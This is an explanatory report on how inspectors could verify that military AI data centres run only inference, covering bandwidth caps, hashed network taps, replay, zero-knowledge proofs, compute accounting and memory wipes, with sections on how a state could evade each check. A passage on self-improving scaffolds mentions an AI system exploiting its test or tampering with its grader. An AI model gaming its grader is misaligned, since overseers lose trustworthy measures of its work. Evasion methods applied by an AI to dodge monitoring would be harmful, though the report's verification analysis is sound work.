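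This result shows that a monitor can detect a basic version of the method. It is weaker evidence on whether a cap would prevent it, because the researchers did not enforce one in this run either. At 1 MB a second, sending 100 GB would take about 28 hours, while the ordinary run, with no cap, took roughly an hour and a half. By this rough estimate, the cap would have slowed low-communication training by a factor of about 20, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary training. That is a much smaller safety margin, though it would still stretch a two-month run to more than three years.

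Scher and Thiergart allowed for such methods in choosing their cap by assuming that groups could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each update to a hundredth of its size. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 MB a second for each group instead of 131 GB, and they set their cap about 100 times below that reduced rate. On the same assumptions, a cap of 10 MB a second would barely slow the run.

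Nobody knows whether both savings would hold for the largest models. According to Scher and Thiergart, exchanging updates every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million weights, but somewhat less well for one with 1.1 billion. The compression result came from fine-tuning, which changes a model less than training it from scratch. Developers have since used a related method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, but they used only 20 copies, and a very large run would need far more. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it unlikely that these methods would ever reduce training traffic to the level of inference traffic. They may be right, but the gap is narrowing because training methods are coming to need less traffic and inference on faster chips needs more.

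Other kinds of training involve little gradient traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention but did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, and methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights.

### From two servers to a military site

The experiment supports the basic mechanism, which should also hold at larger scale because gradients grow with the model while a word of text stays the same size. The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 also support this. But the experiment doesn't show where a verifier should set the limit at a site with thousands of chips. The text model fitted on one server, so little data had to cross the link. Large services often spread a single model over dozens of chips in many servers. The verifier would have to draw the boundary around all of them, and the cap would not limit traffic inside it.

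A single group of chips can already do considerable training. A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 13 years to match the training of GPT-4, which is slow enough to ignore. But Lucid Computing's reference rack of 72 newer chips, using 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, could perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it could match GPT-4's training in 2.3 years and complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days.

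A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 27 of these racks. Even with a perfect interconnect limit, each rack could train a separate small model without sending gradients to another rack. To prevent this, a verifier would have to use smaller groups of chips, which would make large models slower to serve, or check the work in some other way. The limit is therefore more effective against a few very large training runs than against many small ones.

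Military sites may also use AI chips for jobs that are neither training nor ordinary inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention weather simulation as one example they did not test. Armed forces depend on weather forecasts, and chips that share a simulation must exchange data continually because conditions in one area affect the next. Such a job could exceed the cap without training any AI. The operator would then have to move it to other computers or obtain an exception, and the verifier would have more to check with every exception.

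Enforcing the cap would also require monitoring many connections. The researchers watched the main network port on two servers and the links between the chips inside them, but they acknowledge that a complete monitor would have to cover every network port, including those that staff use to manage the machines. A large site has many cables, and one unmonitored link could undermine the cap. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden wireless equipment, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Security engineers are familiar with these tasks, but foreign inspectors would have to examine the inside of the machines at least once.

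Inspectors would not need to see any prompts, answers or weights, because the limiter only has to count the data passing through it and the prover could encrypt that data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a simple software version in a couple of person-weeks, so it is a plausible early measure while governments develop stronger ones. It would be much less useful against a state that wanted to cheat, because the software could not prevent false reports and the researchers tested it against only one basic form of evasion.

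### Video and sensor feeds

Much military inference involves images rather than text. An analyst might use a model to monitor video from dozens of drones, and all that video would have to be sent to the chips. Military models would often receive a great deal of video and produce a few sentences. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's video test doesn't cover this case, because their model received a short caption and produced a clip.

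If one compressed high-definition video feed needs 5 megabits (about 0.6 MB) a second, a cap of 1 MB a second would allow one feed into each group of chips, and a cap of 10 MB would allow 16. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack working at full speed on image-heavy requests could take in 30 to 60 MB a second, so the 10 MB cap would leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of the rack's capacity for such work unused. The company's own cap of 125 MB would allow about 200 feeds, but it would limit training 12.5 times more loosely than the 10 MB cap, and the company notes that the slowdown in training shrinks in proportion as the cap rises.

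Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most groups to text and giving extra oversight to a few that handle larger files. At a military site, those few might do the work the operator least wants outsiders to examine. The operator could instead shrink the data before it reaches the capped chips, for example by having a small model in the drone discard empty footage, but analysts would lose any useful footage the model discarded by mistake.

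Separate limits for each direction would help more. Scher and Thiergart recommend tailoring the incoming and outgoing limits to the operator's declared work. A group of chips that analyses video could have a generous incoming limit and a very tight outgoing one. Since groups that train together must both send and receive updates, the outgoing limit would still obstruct training. But the wide incoming path could also carry new weights from elsewhere, so the verifier would need to check what enters.

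A traffic limit also provides almost no information about which model is running. An approved model and a prohibited one of similar size can produce the same amount of traffic, so a verifier could distinguish them only with evidence of what the chips computed.

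## How can a verifier check what the chips computed?

A verifier can check what chips computed by recording the data that enters and leaves them and later repeating a random sample of the work on another computer to see whether the outputs match. The most detailed designs come from the verification researcher Naci Cankaya. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which he wrote with several colleagues, describes the recording device. His working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, sets out the whole procedure.

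### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at the 10,000-chip site pastes in a report and asks for a summary. The request travels over the site's network to a group of chips running an approved model, and the summary travels back the same way.

Both pass through a network tap, a device on the cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash of the data, which is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a fixed formula produces from data of any length. Changing one letter of the report produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the report. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier.

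From then on, the prover can't substitute a different report or summary, because the hash would no longer match. This fixes the prover's record without revealing it, which computer scientists call a commitment. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to each piece of work.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the analyst's request. The prover must deliver the report, the summary and some technical details to a separate replay server in a sealed room at the site. The server recalculates the hash to confirm that this is the original data. It then runs the declared model on the report and compares the result with the recorded summary. If they match, the verifier learns only that the record passed.

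If the prover can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. If a summary doesn't match, the prover may have lied about the model or the equipment may have made an error, so somebody has to investigate.

Hashes hide long texts better than short ones. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or covering many messages with one hash.

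### Why a replay may not match

Chips don't always produce the same output from the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, so the prover has to record the starting point of its random-number generator. Rounding causes more trouble, because chips keep a limited number of digits and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chips process together. Occasionally the difference changes a token, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

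A verifier could tolerate small mismatches, but the prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full speed could send out a 1 TB model in under three days. The example site, at 1.2 million tokens a second, would need about two years.

The other approach is to make the replay exact. Cankaya argues that the prover only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. The replay server can then add the numbers in the original order, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software he has not yet optimised for speed. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes related software, Hawkeye, that reproduces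 an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

A critic commenting on Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay requires every piece of software at a site to behave the same way every time, and that any update could break this without warning. Cankaya replied that popular inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. This resolves much of the objection for a rule that allows only inference, although a military site with old or custom software might still need a lot of work.

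### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true record. The probability that all n checks do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, and therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the records are false, f is 0.001. With 3,000 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

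| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% |

The total number of records isn't in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. If an average answer has 500 tokens, the example site produces about 200 million answers a day. Replaying 3,000 of them means recomputing 1.5 million tokens, which the site produces in little more than a second. Even if the replay server needed 100 times as much computing per token, the daily check would use only as much computing as the site does in about two minutes.

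A rate of 0.1% would still allow 200,000 false answers a day. At two bytes per token, those answers could carry about 200 MB of hidden data out of the site. Smuggling out a 1 TB model this way would take more than 13 years, with a 95% chance of detection each day, but a very small model could be smuggled out in a day.

The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose and that a replay always exposes a false one. If replays exposed only half of the false records, the verifier would need about 6,000 checks for the same result. Honest records will also fail sometimes. If a fault spoils one in 10,000, a verifier making 3,000 checks a day will have a false alarm every three or four days. Cankaya says that the parties must agree in advance on how to trace the cause, but he doesn't specify a procedure. His critic warns that a cheating state could pass off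 failed checks as false alarms until inspectors got used to ignoring them.

A more basic limitation is that the formula counts records rather than chips. If half of the site's chips answer analysts' queries and are recorded accurately, while the other half train a new model and send nothing out, every record is true and no number of replays will reveal the training.

### A tap that neither side has to trust

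The prover could alter the tap to leave out some of the data, and the verifier could build it to send out more than hashes. Making a chip that two rival states both trust is extremely difficult, so Cankaya and colleagues let each side watch the other's equipment instead. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A fibre splitter, a piece of glass that divides light between two cables, gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else. Both sides can easily inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics.

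The prover might also hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover. For example, network software sets certain numbers in the header of each packet (a small unit of data), and a dishonest operator could use them to encode a message. The device therefore overwrites them with random numbers. If one side picked those numbers alone, it could hide a message in them too, so each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal by varying the gaps between them.

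If the replay is inexact, the model's own answers are the largest remaining way to smuggle data out. A prover could also signal by faking hardware failures, but the researchers estimate this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 chips. The design doesn't restrict hidden information coming in, and it depends on guards and sensors to prevent communication by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not stop them altogether.

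Nobody has built the whole device yet, though stock exchanges already use similar hardware to record trades. The researchers' simulation of the design handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Storage would be fairly cheap. The researchers estimate that a year of records from 100,000 chips would need at most €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. By the same method, a year of text from the example site would fit on about 270 drives costing €135,000. A thousand continuous drone video feeds at 5 megabits a second would fill another 700 drives a year.

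A simpler idea is for the chips to report what they run. Some can already sign a statement about their software, but *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop published by FAR.AI, says this requires trusting the manufacturer and its handling of secret keys. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe a statement signed by an American company's chip at an American base. The workshop account also says that current versions don't suit models whose weights take up several terabytes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a separate processor that issues receipts for a chip's work. It leaves some problems open, such as how to stop a prover from bringing in the results of other computing disguised as training data.

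### Checking that the program was inference

A matching replay shows that the declared program produced the recorded output, but not that the program was inference. A training step is also a program, and if the prover declares it accurately, the replay server will reproduce its output. The verifier can't rely on software to recognise training, because no software can classify every possible program correctly and the prover can disguise its code.

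A list of approved models solves most of this problem. The parties register a hash of each approved model's weights and of the program that runs it, and the replay server accepts only registered combinations. Since training changes the weights, a newly trained model would have a different hash. If the prover secretly used the new model and claimed that an approved one had produced the answers, the replay would not match those answers.

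A defence ministry could register a classified model this way without publishing its weights. Deciding what the parties may add to the list later is harder. Cankaya notes that checking whether a model is on the list is straightforward, but deciding whether it belongs there takes judgement. For example, if an army wanted to register a minor update to a model, the other side would have to be satisfied that the update did not contain the results of a prohibited training run.

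How the verifier enforces the list depends on who trusts the replay server. A verifier that trusts the server can confirm exactly which program and weights it is running. But the server handles the prover's secrets, so the room around it has to prevent leaks. Cankaya proposes putting three small clusters in that room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three clusters agree.

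AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, so a much simpler device would give them the input but withhold the recorded output. A compromised chip would then have to do the computation instead of copying the expected answer. The overhead could be low. If the replay server had 1% of the site's capacity and needed ten times as much computing per task as the original run, it could repeat one task in a thousand, and the verifier could expect to catch a prover after about a thousand falsely reported tasks. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this system, but not the complete room.

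If only the prover trusts the server, the risk of leaks is much smaller, but the verifier can't see which program is running. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a solution in which the prover shows that its work divides into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training a frontier model can't have it.

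A prompt of a million tokens takes up only about 2 MB at two bytes per token. Each training step needs the weights that the previous step produced, which for Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, about 400,000 times as much as the prompt. Every task has to start from the same fixed copy of the model, so a prover that split its training into small tasks could not carry the changed weights from one task to the next.

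Reuter and colleagues argue that even training methods designed to evade the checks would fail. Their argument applies to frontier models, but a state could still train some very small models, since one with a million weights would fit within 2 MB. With sampling, the method should take about as little computation as ordinary replay, but it is new, and its security against a state still needs independent testing.

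### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the replay server. The prover would show that the model with a registered hash turned one piece of hashed data into another. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights, the analyst's report or the summary.

Proving what a model computed takes far more computing than running the model. In one informal test with very small models, proving that a token came from a particular model took over a million times as long as computing the token. Other systems are much faster. Cankaya's draft cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a Llama model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an earlier system called FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce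 a proof as a fast server takes to read the same prompt.

These figures are not directly comparable. The informal test reproduced the chip's rounding exactly, while the faster systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. *FlashProve-Next* describes this simplification as a more fundamental problem than the amount of computation the proofs require, because the simplified model is not the one that the chip ran. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and in the informal test a prover could use these differences to hide about 0.3 bits per token.

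The verifier needs these proofs only for a random sample of tokens, which it can choose after the chips have done the work. Sampling could make the proofs practical, though people who work on verification often dismiss them as requiring too much computation. If the example site set aside 0.1% of its capacity for proofs, and proving a token took a million times as much computation as generating it, the site could prove one token in a billion. That would be one proof every 14 minutes, or about 3,000 in a month, enough to detect a 0.1% rate of false tokens with 95% probability.

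Some specialists objected that each token depends on all the text before it, so a proof might have to cover the whole conversation, which could take another 10,000 times as much computation. The person who ran the informal test replied that the prover could also commit to the model's intermediate results for the earlier text and prove only the latest step. But this would let each false step carry about 30 KB of hidden data instead of a few bytes. A billion undetected false steps could move 30 TB, as much as 37 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Sampling can make the proofs practical, but at a million-fold overhead the samples are too sparse to provide much protection on their own.

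The case is stronger with zkLLM's figures. Cankaya calculates that one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce 3,000. In zkLLM's tests, the computation needed per proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held for Llama 3.1 405B, the same number of proofs would take about 160 chips, or 1.6% of the example site. This is feasible, but the estimate extrapolates to a model 30 times larger and depends on accepting the whole-number version as a substitute. Design errors in such systems have also sometimes let provers "prove" false statements.

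Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a compromise that requires less computation. The prover commits to a record of the model's intermediate steps and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. They tested this on Llama-2-7B. The method gives statistical rather than cryptographic assurance, a tradeoff that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes in several other methods that reduce computation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that zero-knowledge methods could verify even the training of the largest models. If they are right, inspectors could use such methods to check a supervised training allowance.

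### Training that leaves no record

To catch training that sends no data out, a verifier has to check that the verified work adds up to nearly everything the chips could have done. Researchers call this compute accounting. Baker and colleagues also suggest using it against forged records, since a prover with little spare computing power would struggle to produce a convincing false record.

Inference makes the accounting difficult because the example site uses only about 10% of its peak capacity when it serves a large model. A GPT-4-scale training run would take about 7% of what the site's chips could compute in a year at peak speed. Inference could therefore keep every chip busy all year and still leave enough unused capacity for the training run.

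Undeclared training would compete with inference for memory and slow down the answers. A verifier could calculate how long the declared work should take and investigate unexplained delays. The prover could also fill idle capacity with dummy calculations that the verifier checks, but this might slow inference considerably.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a verifier should account for more than 95% of the computing at declared sites. It assumes that a state might hide about 5% of its chips elsewhere, so leaving less than 5% of the computing at declared sites unexplained would not add much to what the state could already do.

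Electricity meters could help a verifier detect hidden work, because that work uses power. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that the verifier needs other checks, such as rerunning the declared work, to reduce the uncertainty. A prover can also control the shape of the power reading. In one demonstration, a program trained a small neural network while making the chip's power use follow the outline of a reclining man.

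Proof of memory tests whether a server has spare memory, rather than spare computing capacity. Training needs memory for the weights, gradients and other data. The verifier therefore has the prover put random data in any memory that the approved model doesn't need, then asks for the contents of random locations and times the replies. A server that had deleted the random data to make room for training would have to fetch it from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from local memory. The difference should be measurable, but he knows of nobody who has shown that a probe on the network can detect it.

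### Memory wipes

In a memory wipe, the prover erases everything on a server and reloads only approved models. This would remove any training progress stored there. To check the erasure, the verifier sends the server a starting number, and the server uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

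Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests on a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and a server with NVIDIA H200s. Amodo allowed one millisecond for each answer. The server's main processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in that time, so Amodo arranged the numbers to make recreating a missing one take at least 65,536 hashes. The server could therefore answer in time only if it had stored the numbers.

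Amodo estimates from its measurements that wiping one tray of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes without the disks. Disks are much slower. A 1 TB drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and Amodo extrapolated from that one drive that a system with 15 TB would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might reduce that time.

Some data might also survive a wipe. Amodo Design's figures can be read to mean that a full wipe would leave more than 100 TB untouched in each rack, because drives contain reserve space that a prover could use by reprogramming the drives. Amodo expects a minimal operating system to reduce the unwiped memory to below about 1 GB, but that would not obviously deal with the drives' reserve space. Keeping the disks outside the racks would avoid both the reserve space and most of the delay.

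How often the racks must be wiped depends on the limit on traffic between them. At 10 MB a second, a prohibited 1 TB model takes 28 hours to load, so a daily wipe would erase it before it finished loading. A 3 GB model would take only five minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. Even one wipe after every hour of work would put the chips out of service 42% of the time. A daily wipe would reduce that to about 3%, and wiping the racks in turn would keep some available at all times.

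### Readiness and lead times

| Method | What it can prove | Overhead | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Which data crossed the boundary, and that the prover has not changed its records | Storage below 1% of the data centre's cost | Parts only |
| Replay on hardware the verifier trusts | An approved model produced the sampled outputs | Perhaps 1% of capacity | Exact replay of a small model, but not the complete sealed room |
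| Replay on hardware only the prover trusts | The sampled tasks are too small and separate for frontier training | Probably similar to other replay | Proposed protocol that still needs independent testing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model produced the sampled outputs, without revealing them | From about 70 times to over a million times the original computing, for each sample | Yes for 13 billion weights, using a simplified version of the model |
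| Compute accounting | The chips had little spare capacity for hidden work | Low, unless dummy calculations slow inference | Not at the 95% level |
| Proof of memory | The servers had little spare memory for hidden work | Probably low | Not with a network probe in a data centre |
| Memory wipes | Almost nothing survived from before the wipe | An estimated 43 minutes without disks, or over 24 hours with them | On a Raspberry Pi, with partial tests on an H200 server |

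*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates what governments could install securely with a year's notice. Its author is confident that they could remove the fast network between racks and cap the remaining traffic. He or she thinks replay and proof of memory would probably be ready, but doubts that memory wipes would be ready. These are one person's judgements after about a week of research. The author later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of some methods within months.

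According to the same analysis, at least one of three methods must work very well before anyone can be confident of slowing training substantially. Compute accounting or proof of memory would have to cover more than 95% of the work, wipes would have to happen every few minutes, or replay would have to leave less than 0.01% of outgoing traffic available for hidden data. The best inexact replay that Cankaya and colleagues cite leaves up to 0.5%, which is 50 times that limit, so meeting the replay target probably requires exact replay.

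Scott Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one to two years, so a lead time of one year is at the short end. Military sites would probably take longer than commercial ones, because their operators would want to examine every foreign device before connecting it. Each side would also want its own security specialists to try to defeat the whole system first.

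## What AI development could continue under an inference-only rule?

An inference-only rule would stop only some AI development. Besides training models, developers improve AI systems by writing better software around a model, testing new training methods and preparing data. They can do much of this work by running models they already have.

| Activity | What it produces | What the chips mostly do | Effect of the rule at declared sites |
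|---|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training | A new model | Training | Prevents it, if the checks work |
| Reinforcement learning | A more capable version of a model | Often inference | Prohibits it, but a verifier may struggle to recognise it |
| Small adaptations | A version for a particular task | A short burst of training | Can stop the site from using the result more easily than from making it |
| Research with existing models | Code, experiment plans, training data and better tools | Inference | Permits it |

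### Large pre-training

Pre-training, usually the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It is the easiest of the four to prevent because it needs thousands of chips for weeks, and interconnect limits block the heavy traffic between those chips.

Proposals differ on how large a training run a treaty should prohibit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, only four of which give figures. Their absolute limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in two others. The 10,000-chip military site would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in eight years. The higher limit would permit a run almost 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

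Any fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then within three years of signing, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that required a GPT-4-scale run at signing. Progress can also come suddenly, since by the same estimate the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips.

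### Reinforcement learning is often mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes this as a repeating cycle. To improve a model's mathematics, for example, developers have it attempt each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely, and the updated model attempts the next problems.

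One common method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each problem with one another. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it gives each attempt a value:

value = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every value is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing it used.

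Developers therefore generate many attempts. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of the time for each training step. In their own tests it took 49% to 58%, partly because the answers were shorter. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and predicts that this share will grow as models take on longer tasks.

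The share of time spent on generation also varies within a single project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes how developers adapted two existing models to Cantonese. In the compute-intensive second stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In a brief first stage, it took only 23% for the larger model.

Generating an attempt is inference, because the weights don't change until later, and developers use the same software for it as they use to serve customers. Developers may also adjust the weights on different chips, so declared inference could support training elsewhere. If generation took 85% of a run, a verifier would readily recognise only the other 15% as training. A hidden site with access to declared inference could then do more training than its own chips could support alone.

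A treaty could prohibit inference for that purpose, but the verifier would need to know what the inference was for. Replay usually helps, because the model generating the attempts changes with every update and soon differs from the approved version. But the model doing most of the computing is not always the one being trained. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers trained a small model to suggest ideas to a large one whose weights stayed fixed. The large model wrote 1,024 answers to each problem, and a judge graded them all, before the researchers adjusted the small model.

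### How complete would verification have to be?

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding targets for verification mainly because of reinforcement learning. Its author thinks that limits on communication alone might hardly slow training. To be confident of a substantial slowdown with current algorithms, the author would want compute accounting or proof of memory that covers over 95% of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or replay that leaves less than 0.01% of output available for hidden data.

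The 0.01% threshold is so low because reinforcement learning can still work when many attempts are discarded. In one cited experiment, results began to worsen when developers kept only one attempt in 16. The threshold would let them keep fewer than one in 10,000.

The 95% target follows from the author's rough assumption that a state might hide about 5% of its chips. If inspectors could show that the state had hidden no more than 1%, then by the same reasoning they would need to account for 99% of the computing at declared sites. A fixed percentage also permits more hidden work as the number of chips grows. Each year, 5% of the chip-hours would be enough for less than a third of a GPT-4-scale training run at the example site, but about 30 such runs across a million military chips.

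The author estimates that any one of the three measures would probably delay training by at least a year, which governments could use to develop stronger protections inside the chips. When the analysis first appeared, the author knew of no prototype that met the thresholds and considered it an open question whether quick verification was feasible. In a later note, the author wrote that the measures could feasibly be developed on short notice and that proof of memory and replay were "probably workable". This change of opinion came from further thought and discussion rather than a successful test.

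According to the analysis, new algorithms could also weaken all three measures, which restrict communication between servers. These restrictions work only because training currently needs much more communication than inference, and the analysis finds no reason why this must remain true. People might need a year or more to find suitable algorithms, but powerful AI systems might find them sooner. Developers could also learn a good deal from many experiments with small models, even if large training runs remained slow. An agreement that began when AI was already accelerating research would therefore be much less reliable.

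### Small adaptations of existing models

Adapting a model to a new language or type of document takes far less computing than creating one. Not counting failed attempts, the Cantonese project used 2,024 GPU-hours for training, including 1,697 for reinforcement learning. If its chips were comparable to H100s, the example site could supply that much computing in about 12 minutes.

Some training methods change very little of the model. LoRA, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention as a possible weakness of interconnect limits, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a table of weights has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. LoRA might train two narrow tables of 160,000 numbers each and add their product to the original. The developers would then adjust only 0.3% as many numbers and send much less data between chips.

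Suppose an army adapts a model with 70 billion weights using 10 million tokens of its own reports. At six operations per weight per token, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 22 minutes on a server with eight H100s. A verifier could not expect to notice every job of that size. But the adapted model would not match the approved weights, so the verifier could still use replay to detect its regular use at a declared site. A strict rule would therefore be better at keeping adapted models out of declared data centres than at preventing their creation.

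MIRI's draft would permit this job. It requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP, and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it is the only one of the eight proposals with an absolute limit on post-training (further training of an existing model). The limit is 10²³ FLOP, which the example site could use up in seven hours. Negotiators would need to decide whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count towards the limit. If attempts made up 85% of the computation and didn't count, the limit would permit nearly seven times as much computation.

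### Research with a fixed model

A model usually works inside other software, called a scaffold or harness, which selects the model's input, lets it use tools and checks its work. When an analyst asks for a report on a port, for example, the scaffold might search a database of ship movements, pass the relevant records to the model, run the code it writes to count the ships, and send the draft back if the totals don't match. A better scaffold can produce a better report from the same weights. Shah (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, argues that an AI agent's success depends as much on this software as on the weights.

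A model can also help improve its own scaffold. Shah describes a cycle in which the system examines records of its failures, proposes changes to the code, tests them and installs the ones that work. Each step requires only inference and ordinary computing. The process can go wrong, for instance if the system learns to exploit the test or tampers with the program that grades it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes changes to scaffolds as typically fast, reversible and specific to a task. These properties would suit an armed force that could not retrain its models.

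Better scaffolds can bring out more of what a fixed model is able to do, but the weights probably limit these gains. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues for this view and concludes that current coding systems with fixed weights behave "like a bounded editor, not a runaway process". It also says that nobody has yet done the decisive experiment, which would vary the scaffold at scale while holding the weights fixed. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that first improves its scaffold and then updates the weights once those improvements level off. Updating the weights would get past this limit, so a ban on training is still useful even when scaffolds can improve freely.

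Researchers can also prepare for training that the rule forbids by having models write code, design experiments and produce training data. At 1.2 million tokens a second, the example site could generate 16 trillion tokens in five months, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Much of that text might be worthless, and training on it would not necessarily improve a model. But a state could store the useful part and, when a pause ended, resume training from a stronger position.

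Testing new training methods requires some training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. The example site could do that much computing in about four minutes. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the effects of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. Preventing large runs would therefore slow research but not stop it.

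People who favour a slowdown disagree about how much this matters. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a way to create superintelligence on modest hardware, whatever governments did about giant data centres, and wanted to restrict the spread of such knowledge. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, which would make limits on computing more effective. A co-author of the scenario was open to stricter rules but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

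MIRI acknowledges in its draft that controls on training would not be enough once a model could substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. The date of an agreement therefore matters a great deal, because if governments waited until such a model existed and then approved it for general use, the rule would let them keep running a model that could find ways around the rule.

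### Could a treaty restrict the research as well?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Aaron Scher of MIRI presented at a workshop in 2026, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify a ban on certain AI research. Scher does not specify which research they should ban. He selected the mechanisms from a larger set, drawing on precedents, related fields and knowledge of how developers work. He grouped them by target and ranked them within each group by informally weighing their benefits, mainly effectiveness against likely violators, against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the work needed to develop them. The list is one specialist's view of which mechanisms deserve attention, and he did not test them.

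Eight of the mechanisms concern covert projects and three aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms or data from spreading. Another five concern declared chips. In Scher's order of priority, they are:

| Mechanism for declared chips | Main difficulty |
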